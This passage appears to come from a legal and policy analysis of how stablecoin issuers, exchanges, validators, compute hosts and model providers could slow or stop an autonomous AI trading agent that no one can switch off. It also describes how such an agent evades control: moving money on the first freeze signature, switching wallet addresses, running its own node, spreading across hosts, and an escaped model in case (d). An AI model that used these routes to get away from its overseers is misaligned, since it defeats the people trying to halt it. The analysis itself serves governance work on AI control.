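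Freezing works better against large sums than small ones. Nobody could have sold $1.8 billion of stablecoins in 40 minutes without crashing the price, but the trading agent in the worked example could sell $30,000 of them in one transaction. The agent might also get a warning, because Tether's freezes have needed several signatures, and the first can appear on the blockchain before the freeze takes effect. AMLBot, a compliance company, calculated in 2025 that about $78 million had been moved out during this delay since 2017. A program that watched for the first signature could move its money in seconds. A cautious deployer would have the agent keep its savings in ether and buy stablecoins only when it had a bill to pay.

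The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to "block, freeze, and reject" unlawful transactions and to carry out lawful orders, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN, OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) explains. Such orders include freezing, seizing or destroying coins. Licensed issuers must be American companies, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). The Act also bars American exchanges from offering coins from foreign issuers, such as Tether, unless those issuers can and will obey such orders.

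Rules that the Treasury proposed in April 2026 would require a stablecoin issuer to identify the customers who buy coins from it directly. The issuer would not have to monitor later trades between other parties, but the law firm Sidley notes that its duties to block transactions and obey orders would still cover those trades. WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026) adds that an issuer would have to act only against a coin or wallet that it can identify with "reasonable particularity". An agent's victims could probably meet that test for a wallet they had traced, but an order against "any wallet the agent may use" would probably fail it, and an agent can create a new address in a fraction of a second. The rules would take effect 12 months after the Treasury issues a final version, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes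 New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

Fast freezes also affect bystanders. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reports that some of the wallets the issuers blocked did not belong to hackers.

### Exchanges and the way out to ordinary money

Stolen or earned tokens buy little until somebody exchanges them for ordinary money. The FBI expected the Bybit thieves to do this eventually (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). Most large exchanges must check who their customers are, and they can freeze accounts. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said that recovering more of the money from the Binance theft depends on finding it at exchanges in time (EconoTimes, *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026).

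Checks at cryptocurrency exchanges do not stop every money launderer. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that a Russian who laundered cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at the exchange HTX. It also found that an address linked to a Sinaloa cartel launderer had received more than $700,000 from accounts at Coinbase.

An agent that pays for its computing in tokens does not need an exchange of this kind, but its deployer probably does, because $91,250 a year in tokens is hard to spend without converting some of it to dollars. Duties on exchanges are therefore more useful for finding the deployer than for stopping the agent.

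### Validators acting alone

Specialised companies called builders assemble most Ethereum blocks, services called relays pass them on, and the validator whose turn it is signs one. Ethereum's experience after the Tornado Cash sanctions of August 2022 showed that any of them could leave out a transaction, and that the only penalty was the lost fee. This contradicts Hu and Rong, who write that a validator who refused particular transactions would break the protocol's rules and face economic penalties.

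The website MEV Watch tracked the share of blocks that came through relays with a policy of excluding sanctioned addresses. The share was 51 per cent in mid-October 2022, peaked at 79 per cent on 21 November, and fell to 47 per cent by February 2023 as validators switched to other relays. These figures overstate actual exclusions, because for many of those blocks there was no Tornado Cash transaction to exclude.

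These exclusions delayed transactions without blocking them. Anton Wahrstätter and colleagues found in a 2023 study that the average wait for a Tornado Cash transaction rose from 15.8 seconds in August 2022 to 29.3 seconds in November. The arithmetic explains why the effect was so small. If a share *s* of blocks leaves a transaction out, the average number of blocks until one includes it is

**1 ÷ (1 − s)**

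If 79 per cent of blocks exclude a transaction, it waits just under five blocks on average, or about a minute. Even at 99 per cent the average wait is 100 blocks, or 20 minutes, which would hamper an agent that trades quickly but not stop it from paying for its computing. To block a transaction completely, validators with more than half the network's stake (the deposits that give them their votes) would have to reject other people's blocks that contained it. Validators did not do this to Tornado Cash, and a law in one country could not easily make them do so.

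Exclusion may also become harder. Ethereum's developers have worked on a change called FOCIL, under which a committee of validators could force waiting transactions into the next block. That would make Hu and Rong's description more accurate. Allen and colleagues report that nearly half of Ethereum's blocks already come from systems that use trusted computing. Someone could design such a system to prevent its operator from filtering transactions, although trusted computing does not do this by itself.

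### Validators acting together

Validators have much more power when they agree, and they have used it against thieves.

| | Ethereum, 2016 | BNB Chain, 2022 | Sui, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief took or created | 3.6 million ether, then about $50 million | 2 million BNB, about $570 million | About $223 million |
| What validators did | Changed the rules to move the ether | Stopped the whole chain | Ignored the thief's wallets, then moved the money |
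| How long it took | 33 days | Hours | Hours to freeze, about a week to move |
| What got away | Nothing on the new chain | About $115 million | About $60 million |

In the Ethereum case, The DAO's code held the stolen ether in a separate fund for about four weeks, which gave people time to respond. Developers first proposed that miners, who then did the work of validators, refuse transactions from that fund. They dropped the idea when researchers showed that an attacker could swamp miners with heavy calculations for which they could not charge. On 20 July most miners adopted new rules that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority kept the old rules, and their chain still runs as Ethereum Classic, where the thief kept the equivalent coins. A fork of this kind removes a program from only one of the two resulting chains.

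BNB Chain had only 26 active validators in October 2022, when they halted it for about eight hours after a theft. They later blacklisted the thief's address. *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026) gives the amount that escaped. Within hours of a theft from the exchange Cetus, validators on Sui froze $162 million by ignoring two wallets. Validators and other holders with 90.9 per cent of the stake then voted for an upgrade that moved the money without the thief's signature.

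Some networks give a small committee the power to move funds without the private key. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, moved 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens out of a wallet linked to the Binance theft. The site's articles are AI-generated, so the details deserve some caution, but the method resembles Sui's, which also didn't require the private key. An agent whose key is in an enclave can therefore still lose its funds, at least on networks whose members can agree quickly.

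Validators are unlikely to agree on stopping the trading agent. Its $10 million loss is smaller than any of these thefts and comes from bad trades, and most of the money is with other traders who may have done nothing wrong. Halting a network to stop one agent with $30,000 would harm every other user. Ignoring a single wallet's transactions, as Sui's validators did, does little harm to other users, but a government could ask validators to do the same to a dissident. A deployer who fears a vote against its agent can choose a network with many validators and a strong tradition of refusing to intervene.

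### Computing

An agent can do less with its money if no one will sell it computing power. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, calls the cost of computing the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI, and thinks people will have to devise almost all the others.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in 2021, and the reporting duty came from one President Biden signed in 2023. The department had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. Later American measures have concentrated on China. Guidance from May 2025 warned cloud companies that they may need an export licence if they know a customer will train AI on advanced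 chips for weapons or military intelligence. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have gone further by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a big model, and to be able to shut off those customers' access.

None of these rules would have affected the trading agent, which spends $150 a day and whose deployer may be American. Thresholds could also miss groups of agents that spread themselves over dozens of cloud companies, as Ball expects them to, because each company would see only a small customer.

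India has imposed a broader duty since 2022, requiring cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address, to record customers' verified names and addresses and keep them for five years. ExpressVPN, NordVPN and several others responded by removing their servers from India.

On a decentralized computing network, the main obstacle to identity checks is that small suppliers are poorly placed to do them. A hobbyist who rents out one graphics card is in no position to judge a foreign passport, and few customers would want to send him a copy. The network's software matches him with customers automatically, and he may see only a wallet address. Cost matters less, since an automated check costs a few dollars at most and the agent pays $4,500 in a typical month. A law would do better to put the duty on whoever runs the marketplace, or to let customers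 show a certificate from a register that has already checked them. Where no company runs the marketplace, hardware owners could still set their software to reject customers without a certificate, though only some would bother. If nine out of ten did, the agent would have to ask ten owners on average before one accepted it.

Hu and Rong point out in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that a compressed 27-billion-parameter model can run on a Mac Mini, which rules aimed at cloud companies would not cover. An agent under pressure could move to such a computer. But somebody must still own the computer, plug it in and leave it on, and a court can reach that person if it can find them.

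#### What enclave makers and networks could refuse

Owners cannot read an enclave's memory, but remote attestation gives them a fingerprint of the code inside. A network could refuse to run any program whose fingerprint was on a blacklist, but a trivial change to the code would produce a new fingerprint and evade the ban. An approved list would be much stronger, because the network would accept only code that a reviewer had read and found to contain, say, an expiry date. Nobody would need to look inside the enclave afterwards. The drawback is that new software would need permission, which many people joined these networks to avoid.

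Processor makers once had a similar power. In the early years of its SGX enclaves, Intel decided which developers could run finished programs in them. From about 2018, it let the owners of some machines make that decision themselves. A manufacturer could take the power back in future chips, but it would then be judging software for the whole world, and it could only prevent programs from starting, not stop those already running.

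A key-management service has more immediate leverage, because it can withhold the key from an agent that is restarting.

### Model providers

A commercial model provider can stop every copy of an agent that relies on a particular account by closing that account, which is one of the few precise ways to halt a swarm. The provider can usually read the agent's requests, which helps it find the right account. This is harder when the agent uses a reseller such as OpenRouter, as TEE_HEE did, because the provider may not know which of the reseller's customers sent a request.

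An agent that runs on an open-weight model has no such supplier, and nobody can recall the model's files once people have copied them. Hu and Rong cite a 2026 review by Casper and colleagues, which concluded that filters, usage policies and central monitoring give no reliable assurance for such models. A duty can have little effect after the first release, and at that point the developer cannot know which of many thousands of users will launch a harmful agent.

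There may not even be a developer to hold responsible. Hu and Rong describe INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that its makers trained further on machines contributed by volunteers around the world. They also cite Long, who calls the danger of such training the "No-Off Problem" because no single participant can halt a model that many have trained together.

### Accounts and websites

Losing a social media account could seriously harm an agent like Truth Terminal, whose income depended on attention, but the trading agent does not need an audience.

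Blocking wallets on a trading website hinders a human criminal more than an AI agent. After the Tornado Cash sanctions, Uniswap Labs blocked 253 wallet addresses from its site, but the contracts behind the site still accepted transactions from them. People rely on the site because writing a transaction by hand is difficult, whereas an agent can write one without difficulty.

The companies that connect programs to a blockchain are a better target for these duties. Infura and Alchemy, which many wallets use to send transactions to Ethereum, both cut off Tornado Cash in August 2022. An agent can avoid such companies by running its own Ethereum node, though this takes some extra computing.

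### Checking customers, acting on notice and paying for harm

A legislature could put any of three duties on these suppliers, and European law already has examples of the first two.

| Duty | Existing example | How an agent gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Check customers before serving them | Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online marketplaces must verify traders' names and addresses | A nominee, a stolen identity or a supplier that does not check |
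| Act when somebody reports a problem | EU law gives online services one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order | Moving to another supplier before the order arrives |
| Pay for harm that the customer causes | A US bar that serves a drunk customer may, in many states, have to pay for the crash that follows | Suppliers abroad or without assets |

Customer checks are the only duty that applies before any harm occurs. They are most useful for finding a deployer afterwards, and are least effective against someone who plans ahead. The GENIUS Act rules combine these checks with a duty to act on notice. A stablecoin issuer must know its direct customers, but has to act against other holders only when it has a reason to.

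A duty to act on notice is a small burden for a supplier. If a fifth of what the agent pays for computing is profit, dropping the agent costs its host $10,950 a year. However, a court may take days to act, while an agent can move in minutes. Private reports would be faster but easier to abuse, since a rival trader could report a harmless agent to put it out of business. A sensible compromise would let suppliers suspend an agent for a day or two on a credible private report and require an official order for any longer suspension.

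Liability for harm gives suppliers the strongest incentive but also does the most unintended harm. Without a stop function, the agent causes an expected loss of $500,000 a year, about 46 times its host's profit from one customer. If the host cannot tell such agents from other customers, it will lose money once they make up more than about one in 46 of its customers. It would have to raise everyone's prices or stop serving anyone it did not know. Large cloud companies could manage this, but owners of single machines would probably leave the market unless they were anonymous and could ignore the law.

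### Protecting suppliers who cannot see

Existing law protects many suppliers from liability. The Digital Services Act protects companies that merely carry data, whatever they know about it, although courts can still order them to block content. It protects hosting companies only if they do not know about illegal content or remove it promptly when they learn of it. Neither kind of company has a general duty to monitor its users. These protections concern content, so they would fit an agent's social media posts better than its trades. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for an Islamic State attack in Istanbul, because giving the group the same service it gave everyone else did not amount to aiding the attack.

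There is a good case for extending this protection to people who host enclaves. A hospital may rent an enclave to analyse patients' records because the machine's owner cannot read them. If owners were liable for whatever ran inside, they would have to demand access or refuse the work, and honest customers would lose their privacy. An owner who earns a few dollars a day from a spare computer has also contributed very little to a $10 million loss.

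Suppliers' inability to see what their services are used for is at least partly a choice. Hu and Rong write that current networks are designed on the view that any capacity to intervene is a weakness, and that this is a design choice rather than a technical necessity. If choosing not to see removed all duties, every supplier would have a reason to choose it. Deployers have a similar incentive to give up control when liability falls only on whoever can stop the agent.

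In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind to a fact if he believes there is a high probability that it is true and deliberately avoids finding out. A company that hosts a sealed program for a stranger would rarely meet this test, but one that advertised hosting for agents nobody can stop and kept no records of its customers might well meet it.

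Conditional protection from liability seems the best answer. A host would not be liable for harm it could not see, as long as it kept payment records, switched off any machine a court identified, and did not put the same program back on another. A host can do all of these things. Marketplaces and key-management services could have heavier duties, since they deal with many customers and can set conditions for all of them. Cable companies and individual validators could have lighter ones, because a cable company's refusal of service would do great harm to others and a single validator's refusal would achieve little.

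### What cutting off supply can do

Suppose that the trading agent keeps half its $30,000 in stablecoins and half in ether, and that issuers freeze the stablecoins.

| Further measures | Daily income | Daily cost | How long the agent can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | $150 | No limit |
| Buyers and exchanges cut off all its income | $0 | $150 | 100 days |
| The same, and the hosts that still accept it charge triple | $0 | $450 | About 33 days |

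The freeze alone takes $15,000 from the agent but does not stop it. Suppliers have to act together to cut off the resources it needs to run. The second row is optimistic, because an exchange whose code no one can change will trade with anyone. Slowing the agent is easier. Higher prices leave it less money for copies, and each move to a new host gives investigators another payment to trace.

Ball warns that such pressure can backfire by pushing the agent into crime. It also recovers none of the $10 million except what suppliers freeze before the recipient spends it.

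### Supplier duties in the four cases

In case (a), the victims can sue the deployer, but he cannot stop the agent. Its suppliers can at least slow it. A court could order the deployer to name the network, wallets and services he chose at launch, and then issue orders to each supplier. This is probably the fastest way to slow an agent whose deployer is willing to help.

In case (b), if the man is dead, the same information may be in his papers or on his computer. If he is abroad, an American stablecoin issuer or exchange may still be within reach when he is not. If he is bankrupt, the suppliers are unaffected, because the agent pays its own bills.

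Suppliers matter most in case (c), because their records may identify the deployer. In 2021 the English High Court ordered Binance to disclose what it knew about unidentified people accused of taking $2.6 million from Fetch.ai, a company that develops software agents. The trading agent's victims could trace the $250 a day to an exchange and ask for a similar order. If the exchange could name the deployer, they would be in case (a) or (b). A deployer who never cashed out or who used a nominee would stay hidden.

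In case (d), no surplus leaves the agent's wallet, so there is no deployer's account to find, and suppliers may be the only people who can act against the agent. Their chances of success depend largely on the size of the escaped model. A small model could run almost anywhere, but a leading laboratory's largest model needs a cluster of expensive processors that relatively few companies rent out. Those companies could check every new customer for a few days after a warning. The developer can help by immediately telling suppliers what to look for, including a fingerprint of the model's files, although a host can search for those files only on machines whose contents it can read.
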